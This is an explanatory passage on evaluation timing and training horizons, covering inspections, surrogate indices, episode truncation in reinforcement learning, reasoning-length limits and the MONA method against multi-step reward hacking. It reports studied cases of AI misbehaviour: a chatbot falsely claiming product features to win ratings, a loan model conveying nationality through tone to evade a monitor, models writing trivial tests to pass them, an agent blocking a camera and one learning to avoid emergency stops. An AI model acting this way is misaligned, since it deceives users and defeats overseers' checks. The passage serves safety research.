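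Here Δ is the gap between the two best arms, and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The theorem allows for reordering because a strategy that always picks the first arm would have no regret if that arm were the best.

This floor on simple regret rises as cumulative regret falls. The best strategies for cumulative regret keep it to about ln n, the natural logarithm of n. The floor is then (Δ/2) · n^(−D), which shrinks only as a power of n. If an agent pulls all arms equally often, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, but its simple regret falls exponentially.

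Bad luck explains the difference. A 60% arm fails five times in a row about 1% of the time. An agent that wants low cumulative regret can then pull an arm that looks poor only about ln n more times, and ln n only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, when n rises from 100 to 10,000. The agent may therefore never find out that it has rejected the best arm. If it pulls every arm 30 times regardless of early results, the chance that the 60% arm fails every time is about one in a trillion.

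Despite the theorem, an agent with low cumulative regret is guaranteed to make a fairly good recommendation, though not the best possible one, if it recommends each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the pulls. Its expected simple regret is then exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by n. Bubeck and colleagues also found that strategies built for low cumulative regret can beat equal sampling when n is small or moderate.

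Better strategies for simple regret also use the rewards from earlier pulls. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which samples the remaining arms equally and drops the worst one after each phase. All these results assume that pulling an arm doesn't change it. They concern what an agent gives up to gather information, whereas Invest and Harvest change the business itself.

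### Checks at unknown dates

The owner can also keep the date of the check secret. Suppose the owner rolls a die at the start and checks the balance once, at the end of the month it shows. Earnings in month t count if the check comes in month t or later, which happens with probability (7 − t)/6. These are the same weights as in the average, so each plan's expected score is its average balance. A manager who wants the highest expected score therefore chooses Steady, but would have chosen Invest if the owner had announced a check at month 6. Secrecy doesn't lengthen the evaluation horizon, because earnings after month 6 still don't count. It also makes earnings within the six months count for less the later they come.

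Secrecy does make it harder to profit from inflating the balance. Suppose the manager can spend 1 to make the balance look 4 higher for one month. If the manager knows the date of the check, this yields a profit of 3. In the first month of the die-roll scheme, the expected gain is only 4/6, which is less than the cost. But each month that passes without a check makes one more likely the next month. The chance of a check this month, given that it hasn't come yet, rises from 1/6 in month 1 to 1/4 in month 3, 1/3 in month 4 and certainty in month 6. Inflating the balance therefore breaks even on average in month 3 and is profitable from month 4 onwards.

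A constant chance of a check avoids most of this. Suppose the check comes each month with probability p, and at month 6 if it hasn't come earlier. As with the workshop that might close after any month, the expected score is a discounted return with γ = 1 − p, so the earlier thresholds for a manager who discounts apply. Invest is the best plan if p is below about 21%, and Harvest is if p is above about 28%. At p = 20%, Invest slightly beats Steady, and the trick loses money in every month except the last. At p = 30%, the manager has reason to choose Harvest and to dress up the books.

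These figures apply when the first check determines the whole payment. If the owner keeps checking at random dates and pays for the change in balance since the previous check, the balances in between cancel out as before, so only the date of the last check affects the total.

### When surprise is worth it

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) worked out the best timing for an inspector who pays for each inspection. In their model, a firm's quality is high or low and can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and an inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. Effort raises the firm's earnings only if the next inspection comes before the effect of that effort has faded, so the firm keeps making an effort only if the next inspection is always soon enough.

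With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection. The inspector has to keep the gaps short enough to motivate it even then, and this makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the period. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive the same at all times, so the inspector can set it at the minimum. The condition for full effort is

E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ q

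where τ is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the speed at which quality can change, and q rises with the cost of effort. For example, let r + λ be 0.5 a year and q be 0.6. Fixed inspections can then be at most about 1.02 years apart, while random ones can be 1.33 years apart on average. The random schedule needs nearly a quarter fewer inspections.

Fixed dates are better if the inspector mainly wants information, as a school regulator may when helping families choose between schools. There is little new to learn soon after an inspection, so a random visit may come too early to be useful. When both information and incentives matter, the best policy may combine fixed and random timing. The inspector leaves each firm alone for a set period, then inspects some firms immediately and gives the rest a constant chance of a visit. Varas and colleagues note that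 American restaurants get random hygiene inspections, while aircraft are inspected regularly, in some cases every 400 to 600 flight hours.

Much of the case for surprise depends on the inspection showing only the current state. If it exposes any neglect since the job began, a burst of effort just before the date doesn't help. The best timing then depends on how the work affects the length of the job:

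- An entrepreneur who works hard may end the project sooner by achieving a breakthrough. One who slacks expects the project to continue, so a fixed future inspection is a real threat, and regular checks are the cheapest.
- A bank that manages its risks well prevents a breakdown. If it is careless, it may fail before a distant inspection, which therefore has little deterrent effect. A constant chance of an early visit is then cheapest.

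If the work doesn't affect how long the job lasts, the two schedules cost the same. If neglect leaves traces only sometimes, a second inspection soon after the first will usually give the same result, which is a reason to space inspections out. If a burst of effort can remove the traces, random dates are again better.

Fixed inspection dates can also be the better choice when an agent can voluntarily report its own breaches of the rules, as in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021). In the best arrangement for the inspector, fixed inspections achieve the highest possible compliance, and the inspector suspends them while the agent reports a breach.

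Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that American nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, even though inspectors usually don't announce their visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of the same problem in evaluating AI companies, where a predictable schedule may give developers time to tidy up documents or influence how staff behave. It considers unannounced spot checks and reviews after important events. Such reviews avoid a fixed calendar, but they rely on the developer to report the event, and the developer and evaluator may disagree about whether it calls for a new review.

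### When others revise the work

A final result may reveal little about early effort if other people have changed the work in between. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, models an analyst who writes a first report that is either right or wrong, and more likely to be right with more effort. Reviewers then revise it without knowing how hard the analyst worked. Ye describes the review with two probabilities. Preservation, S, is the chance that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, and repair, R, is the chance that a wrong first report does.

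If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by d, it raises the chance of a correct final report by d(S − R). If the reviewers fix nearly every mistake, S and R are almost equal, so the analyst's effort barely affects whether the final report is correct. The employer can instead reward agreement between the first and final reports, which effort makes more likely by d(S + R − 1). When both increases are positive, agreement is the stronger signal of effort if R is above 1/2.

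For example, let effort raise first-report accuracy from 60% to 80%, so that d is 0.2, and let S be 0.95.

| Review | R | Effect of effort on final correctness | Effect of effort on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.85 | 2 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Weak | 0.20 | 15 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

If the effort costs the analyst 1, the employer needs a bonus of 50 for a correct final report under thorough review, but only 6.25 for agreement. Under weak review, the bonuses are about 6.7 for a correct final report and 33 for agreement. If the reviewers copy the first report, agreement is certain and the employer learns nothing about effort from it.

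Ye also studies a chain in which each reviewer sees only the previous report and one piece of new evidence. As long as the evidence can overturn the first report, each extra reviewer makes the final result a weaker signal of the analyst's effort and makes agreement a stronger signal. Ye assumes that the analyst can't tailor the report to what reviewers will accept. An analyst who could might write whatever reviewers would leave unchanged, which would make agreement somewhat weaker evidence.

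When possible, the best option is to keep the first report and compare it with the truth once that is known. Effort then changes the score by the full 20 percentage points, and a bonus of 5 is enough. No record of later revisions can improve on that.

### Predicting results that arrive too late

Sometimes the result that matters will arrive years after the evaluator has to decide. The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed, estimates such results from short-run measures. The evaluator uses historical data to learn how the short-run measures relate to the long-run outcome. In a new experiment, the evaluator applies this relationship to the short-run results of the people who received a treatment and those who didn't. The difference between the two average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions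 behind the method:

- Unconfoundedness: in the experiment, no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: for people with the same short-run measures and background, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help to predict the long-run outcome.
- Comparability: the short-run measures and background predict the long-run outcome in the same way in the historical data and in the experiment.

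*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to price discounts for subscribers. Surrogacy here means that discounts affect long-term retention and revenue only through things the company can already observe, such as subscribers' content use and short-run payments. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of stability. The link between short-run and long-run results must be the same with and without the treatment, and in old and new data.

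The business example breaks the surrogacy assumption because each plan also affects month 6 through the equipment and the unfinished investment, which the month-3 balance doesn't include. Suppose the owner's records come from businesses like Steady, whose balance doubles between month 3 and month 6. A prediction based on the month-3 balance would repeat the earlier extrapolation error, ranking Harvest first and Invest last. Companies sometimes use a rule this simple. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls it an autosurrogate, which uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

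Adding more short-run measures, such as the condition of the equipment, makes surrogacy more plausible. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the short-run measures. For example, loyal customers may use a service more and also stay longer, so the historical data would exaggerate how much extra use increases retention. A change to the service could even raise short-term use and lower long-term retention, which is called the surrogate paradox.

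Using the index as a score may also change the historical relationship between the short-run measures and the long-run result. The historical data come from managers whose pay didn't depend on the index. Once it does, a manager has a reason to improve the short-run measures whether or not the long-run result improves too.

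## Training experiments on where the episode ends

Training episodes often stop at a limit that isn't part of the task. An engineer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may reset it every few hundred steps so that it practises from many different positions. Stopping an episode at such a limit before the task has ended is called truncation. If the training program records a truncation as a real ending, the agent learns to expect no reward after that point.

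### Time limits in simulated control

Many agents learn by estimating the value of each state, which is the return they can expect from there on. After each step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

Using one estimate to improve another like this is called bootstrapping. At a real ending, such as a fall, no rewards follow, so the target is just the last reward. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues call it a common mistake to apply the same rule to time limits, and they examine what happens when programs do.

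Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it walks, and γ is 0.99. Walking forever has a value of 100. If all walking states look the same to the robot and every episode stops after 50 steps, one learning target in 50 is just 1, with no future reward included, and the value estimate settles at about 34. With 300-step episodes, it settles at about 75. The 50-step limit has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.97, which unintentionally shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 34.

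The right fix depends on whether the deadline is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the same position is worth more with 200 steps to go than with two. Pardo and colleagues therefore add the remaining time to what the agent observes. If the deadline exists only in training, the program should bootstrap at the cut-off as it does at any other step, using the agent's learned estimate as the value of the final state.

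One experiment compared two repairs, telling the agent how much time remains and bootstrapping past the cut-off. It used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts three steps. An agent with neither repair always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time. An agent that knows the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it and otherwise stays put. An agent that bootstraps past the cut-off heads for the goal worth 50. The agent with neither repair therefore has the wrong policy whether the deadline is part of the task or only a cut-off used in training.

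An agent that knows how much time remains can behave differently near the end of an episode. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes were limited to 300 steps and the remaining time was one of its inputs, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Throwing itself forward is the best plan if the deadline is real, but a bad one if the robot is supposed to keep hopping.

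For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in 300-step episodes and then let them run for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped at the cut-off did much better than the standard ones. Even with training episodes of only 200 steps, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, a ball had to push a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test runs lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent again did far better.

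The mistake can also harm the many agents that store past steps and learn from them again later. As such an agent improves, it reaches the time limit more or less often than before, so its old records of where episodes ended become misleading. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, a larger memory slowed learning considerably. Once the agent bootstrapped at the limit, memory size made almost no difference.

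### Later treatments of the same bias

Bootstrapping at time limits has since become normal. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data, and the software library *rl-triton* (2026) distinguishes endings from truncations. It is still easy to get wrong, because simulators often reset at once and the next state the program sees may be the start of a new episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, solves this by saving the state from just before the reset. The program re-estimates that state's value each time it uses the record, because a saved estimate would go out of date.

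In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) let the run continue instead. Before the main training, they teach the part of the agent that estimates values by adding up the rewards from complete runs. Stopping these runs at the usual limit would leave out later rewards, so they extend the limit until discounting makes any remaining rewards negligible. On 15 simulated robot tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps the agents needed to reach a target score by 10.4% on average. This approach requires extra simulation but uses rewards that the agent actually received, whereas bootstrapping depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

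The opposite error, marking an interruption as an ending, can teach an agent to avoid being interrupted. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can halt the agent with an emergency stop. When the program recorded each stop as a real ending, the agent learned to avoid stops at the expense of its task, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward added for this stage of training was set to zero. A stopped agent can't collect later rewards, so the ending itself acts as a penalty. The researchers removed this penalty by treating each stop as a truncation and still counting the value of the state that followed.

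### A limit on the length of an answer

When developers train language models to reason, an episode is often a single response. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which a program checks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the length of an episode depends on the model, because the response ends when the model produces an end marker. Developers also set a maximum length. A response that reaches it usually has no answer to check, so it earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

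*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving cut-off responses the same reward as wrong ones penalises sound reasoning merely for being long. The paper builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that out of 16 responses, eight are correct, five are wrong and three are cut off. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, the average is 0, and training discourages the three unfinished responses as strongly as the five wrong ones, even if all three would have reached the right answer with another thousand tokens.

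GRPO doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states, so it can't bootstrap from a value estimate at the cut-off. Yu and colleagues instead tried overlong filtering, which excludes truncated responses from the update. They also tried a soft length penalty, which starts above 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

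The experiment trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Each row of the table adds one change to the row before.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to become likelier | 38 |
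| + soft punishment for length | 41 |
| + equal weight for each token instead of each response | 42 |
| + only problems that the model solves sometimes but not always | 50 |

Of the 20 points gained, 9 came with the two changes to how training treats long responses. But each gain depends on the changes made before it, so the table doesn't show how much either change would add alone or in a different order. The competition has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds about three points.

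*VL Norm* (2025) tested both changes on an arithmetic puzzle with a model about a tenth of the size, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest responses, probably because responses that ran over the limit were no longer penalized, which removed the incentive to finish within it. The soft punishment led to the shortest responses, which left the model less room to explore.

The limit also may not interrupt much good reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens when testing versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and almost as many responses hit the limit as before, so most of the responses that passed 32,000 tokens were not close to finishing. Larger models may make better use of the extra tokens.

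Models also adapt to the limit during training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses were cut off at the start of training, but this share soon fell and stayed low. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a model that originally hit a 32,000-token limit in 22.55% of its test responses. After training, it hit the limit in 6.54%, and its average response shrank from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. Its accuracy also rose, so in this case the shorter responses were not a sign of hurried work.

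Limiting the number of attempts also introduces a bias, which is largest for the hardest problems. *ReAPO* (2026) trains a model to need as few attempts as possible, but stops counting failures after K. If every attempt succeeds with a probability of at least q, the limit leaves out at most (1 − q)^(K+1)/q failures on average. For q = 20% and K = 20, this is about 0.05, so the limit hardly matters. If every attempt has only a 1% chance, the model fails 99 times on average before it succeeds, and a limit of 20 leaves out about 81 of those failures.

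Truncation can also be used to counter padding. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) truncates only responses that are extremely long compared with the others, and only on problems where every sampled response is correct, then grades the shortened versions again. This assumes the extra length is redundant rather than a search for the answer, since the model already solves these problems reliably.

### Scoring the reasoning at several points

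Instead of deciding what to do with unfinished responses, developers can ask the model for its best answer at several points along the way. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, cut each line of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut they have the model write a short answer based on what it has so far. The reward is a weighted average of the four results:

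J = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄

Here r₁ to r₄ are the average scores of the answers at the four cuts, and the weights P₁ to P₄ add up to 1. The weights determine how much reward the model loses by being slow. The next table gives the total reward for reasoning that first reaches the right answer at a given cut and keeps it from then on.

| Right answer from | Only the last cut counts | Weights rise with length | Equal weights |
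|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Equal weights have the same bias as the average monthly balance, which ranked Invest last. Suppose a careful method finds the right answer 90% of the time but needs all 8,000 tokens, while a quick one finds it 40% of the time within 2,000. With equal weights, the careful method scores 0.225 and the quick one 0.4. Qi and colleagues prove that J can't exceed the expected final score if the model always makes the best use of its reasoning, and they infer that raising J should also raise final performance. As the example shows, though, the plan with the highest J may not have the best final answer.

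In practice they found almost no such loss. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of problems.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens (%) | Average accuracy over 32 budgets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| New method, only the last cut counts | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| New method, weights rise with length | 52.6 | 45.6 |
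| New method, equal weights | 52.5 | 46.0 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from other parts of the method. When only the last cut counted for the reasoning, the model still practised writing answers from all four cuts, and the researchers used the earlier scores to judge how much each later stretch contributed. This version beat GRPO by 2.0 points in final accuracy and 1.9 points on average over the budgets. Switching to equal weights raised the average by another 1.1 points but lowered final accuracy by 0.2.

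The intermediate scores can still help a model learn to give better final answers. In a separate test, the researchers added only the weighted rewards to GRPO, giving later cuts more weight. Final accuracy rose and the reasoning became shorter. Several scores show roughly where the reasoning first led to the right answer, whereas a single score at the end credits every token equally. A plain length penalty also shortened the reasoning, but it lowered accuracy.

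Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reward progress instead. They divide the reasoning into blocks, such as separate attempts at a problem. After each block, they estimate how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop there. The block earns a bonus equal to the change in this probability, on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer. They aim for low cumulative regret, which here means the gap between the model's chance of success and that of the best possible model, summed over the whole response.

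If these bonuses were added together, the intermediate terms would cancel, as they do with the monthly payments for changes in the balance. The bonuses still affect training because the objective credits each block with only its own progress. A block that makes later progress possible but doesn't yet help the model guess the answer therefore gets no bonus. Qi and colleagues criticise this as a greedy strategy that looks only one block ahead. The reward for the final answer partly offsets this because it covers the whole response.

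Qu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. One model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.9% with the progress bonus and to 55.0% with GRPO, but fell to 50.8% with a length penalty. The other's rose from 44.9% to 47.1% with the bonus and to 46.0% with GRPO. Qu and colleagues describe the gains from the bonus as two to three times those from GRPO, a difference of about one percentage point for each model. Training with the bonus also required more computing.

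The bonus seemed to help beyond the training limit of 16,384 tokens. When the researchers made the models continue to 32,768 tokens, those trained with the bonus still had lower regret per token than the others at these longer lengths. However, when the same researchers examined an existing 32-billion-parameter model on problems where it used more than 40 blocks, its accuracy didn't improve steadily with further blocks and sometimes fell. This model had learned by imitating the responses of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training rewarded the final answer and not the progress made in each block.

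### When the feedback comes before the result

A program can check a mathematical answer immediately, but the value of advice depends on what happens after the person follows it. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such early ratings reward bad advice.

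In the main experiment, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose between three options or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the features of each option, but the customer has to ask about them. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

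A large language model played the customer. In each scenario it talked to two shops' chatbots and chose the one it preferred, and the researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. In one version, the customer chose straight after the conversations. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, the customer chose only after deciding what to buy and learning from a simulation whether the product had the required feature.

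With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average score of its customers' purchases was −0.71. It had learned to say that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average purchase score rose to 0.18. The chatbot could learn to make false claims without planning a deception, because those claims raised its ratings and customers gave the ratings before they were disappointed.

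The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who each took part in one shopping scenario. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
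| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an evaluator who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. However, participants gave the second rating within the same five-minute session, and they were not spending their own money on a television they would have to keep.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence it. If customers have to predict how satisfied they will be, the chatbot can raise their rating by making them too optimistic. A simulation that doesn't take the conversation into account removes this advantage. When they replaced the large model in the simulation with the small one they were training, the average purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

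Hindsight helps only with the results it reveals. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended a suitable model for $950 and said it was the only one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but not that a cheaper model also did, so the feedback didn't penalise the omission. In principle, telling the customer about all the options would have exposed it.

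The evidence that the simulated customer resembles real people is also limited. In another study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority about the better shop in all ten. It also made the same decisions as the participants 95% of the time. Ten simple shopping scenarios are weak evidence of how well a model could predict reactions to, for example, medical or career advice.

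### From short episodes to open-ended work

Hopper could go from 200-step episodes to a million steps because hopping is repetitive. The robot is in much the same position after 50 steps as after 50,000, so short episodes contain almost everything it will encounter. In the cube task, every new target is another version of the same problem. Open-ended work may lead to situations that no short episode contains, such as a program that has become too complicated to change or a customer who has lost patience after a year of small disappointments.

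Bootstrapping can't make up for missing experience. Suppose an agent learns to run the small business in episodes that always begin with sound equipment and stop after month 3. It never sees the losses that follow Harvest, so it has no data for estimating what the business is worth at the cut-off. If some episodes begin with worn equipment, the agent experiences those losses and can learn to avoid causing them, even though no episode lasts longer than three months. Pardo and colleagues also recommend varied starting states, because bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and an agent may not explore enough from a fixed start. For open-ended tasks, the designer has to know which late situations to include.

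The experiments on response length provide less evidence about deferral. Bad reasoning on a mathematics problem leads to a wrong answer, not to damage that appears later, such as worn equipment or lost customers. These experiments can show that training with a length limit makes models answer briefly or too soon, but not whether an agent would delay damage until after a checkpoint if it could.

The shopping experiment includes only one delayed cost, which follows directly from a single purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with several stages may need simulations that adapt to the situation. They prove that the error from stopping the hindsight after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows, but the proof assumes discounted rewards and outcomes drawn from the right distribution. To train an agent to manage a year-long project, a developer would need a simulation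 that stays reliable many months ahead, or would have to wait for the real results.

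## Short-sighted training and goals that outlast the scored period

Some safety researchers want very capable agents to have shorter planning horizons, whereas the engineers who repaired time limits wanted agents to look further ahead. The researchers' concern is that a long horizon gives an agent time to influence what its evaluation will find. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on an inspection in June has months to arrange what the inspector will see.

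### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two kinds. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a chatbot flattering a user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as blocking a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected.

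Developers usually correct the reward after they notice a hack, which works only if somebody can recognise the hack. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If the reward is faulty, however, a baffling plan that scores well could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

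MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes the expected value of

r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) · r_T

MONA favours the action that maximizes

r_t + A_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward and A_t is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All the foresight that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer, who may think for as long as necessary but must not base the approval on what happened afterwards.

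Approval works like a terminal value added at every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the one-step agent acts optimally. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Suppose the workshop has two months left, and the owner will pay an extra 7 if a gauge shows good equipment at the end. In the first month, the manager can spend 1 to jam the gauge. An honest manager earns 3 in the first month and 3 + 7 in the second, for a total of 13. A manager who jams the gauge and then runs the workshop down earns 3 − 1 in the first month and 5 + 7 in the second, for a total of 14, so ordinary training favours jamming the gauge. Under MONA, jamming the gauge costs 1 in the first month and brings nothing in return unless the owner approves of it.

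The manager can still gain by misleading the owner about the current month's action. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. The method turns a multi-step problem into a single-step one, and they expect the single-step problem to be easier to detect and prevent.

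MONA's argument for short horizons differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, who recommended planning less far ahead when the agent's forecasts are poor. MONA is meant for an agent that forecasts well but pursues a faulty reward.

### Three tests of the method

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of the first model's tests that it passed. The researchers told the first model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn on these problems. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method.

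With ordinary training, the models learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Their measured reward was high, but they did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the way the model had written the tests.

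The second environment was a loan office. The model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. Another model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the sign of the applicant's income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision earned +1 or −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

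Ordinary training took the model above that limit, although the average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary models' performance fell sharply. The change didn't affect the MONA models, which scored close to 0.4.

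The penalty did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, and the designers want the agent to stop at one. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The second box adds 1 to the reward, and step penalties total at most 0.5 because an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so completing the detour always increases the total reward.

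Here the researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized. With one step and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, this hack appeared only at longer horizons. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

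A separate experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training made it unlearn this behavior, so the method can remove an existing hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

### The price of a short horizon

A MONA agent will earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition. It won't learn plans that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or, like AlphaGo's surprising move, excellent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought would do limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first.

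The method also depends on the size of a step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer, which is a hack within one step. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for an agent far more capable than people.

A shorter horizon is not always safer. An agent can take the first half of a hack because that step happens to earn a good reward by itself, and then complete the hack. The paper also gives a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, much like the fork where looking further ahead led to a worse total. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones the agent is trained to find, but they do not prove that MONA prevents multi-step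 hacking.

Safety depends a lot on how the overseer decides what to approve. The next table lists six methods, from the one judged safest to the one judged least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can learn only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can learn only plans whose point the overseer can see |
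| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may foresee a successful hack and give it a high value |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

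In the loan office experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on outcomes by giving each summary to a frozen model and rewarding the summary according to that model's decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, even though it was optimizing only one step. A better forecast can therefore make the method less safe if it also assigns value to results that come from cheating. Liang and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their shopping experiment, where feedback after the outcome made chatbots more honest. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, which is a single-step hack, but can encourage multi-step hacks.

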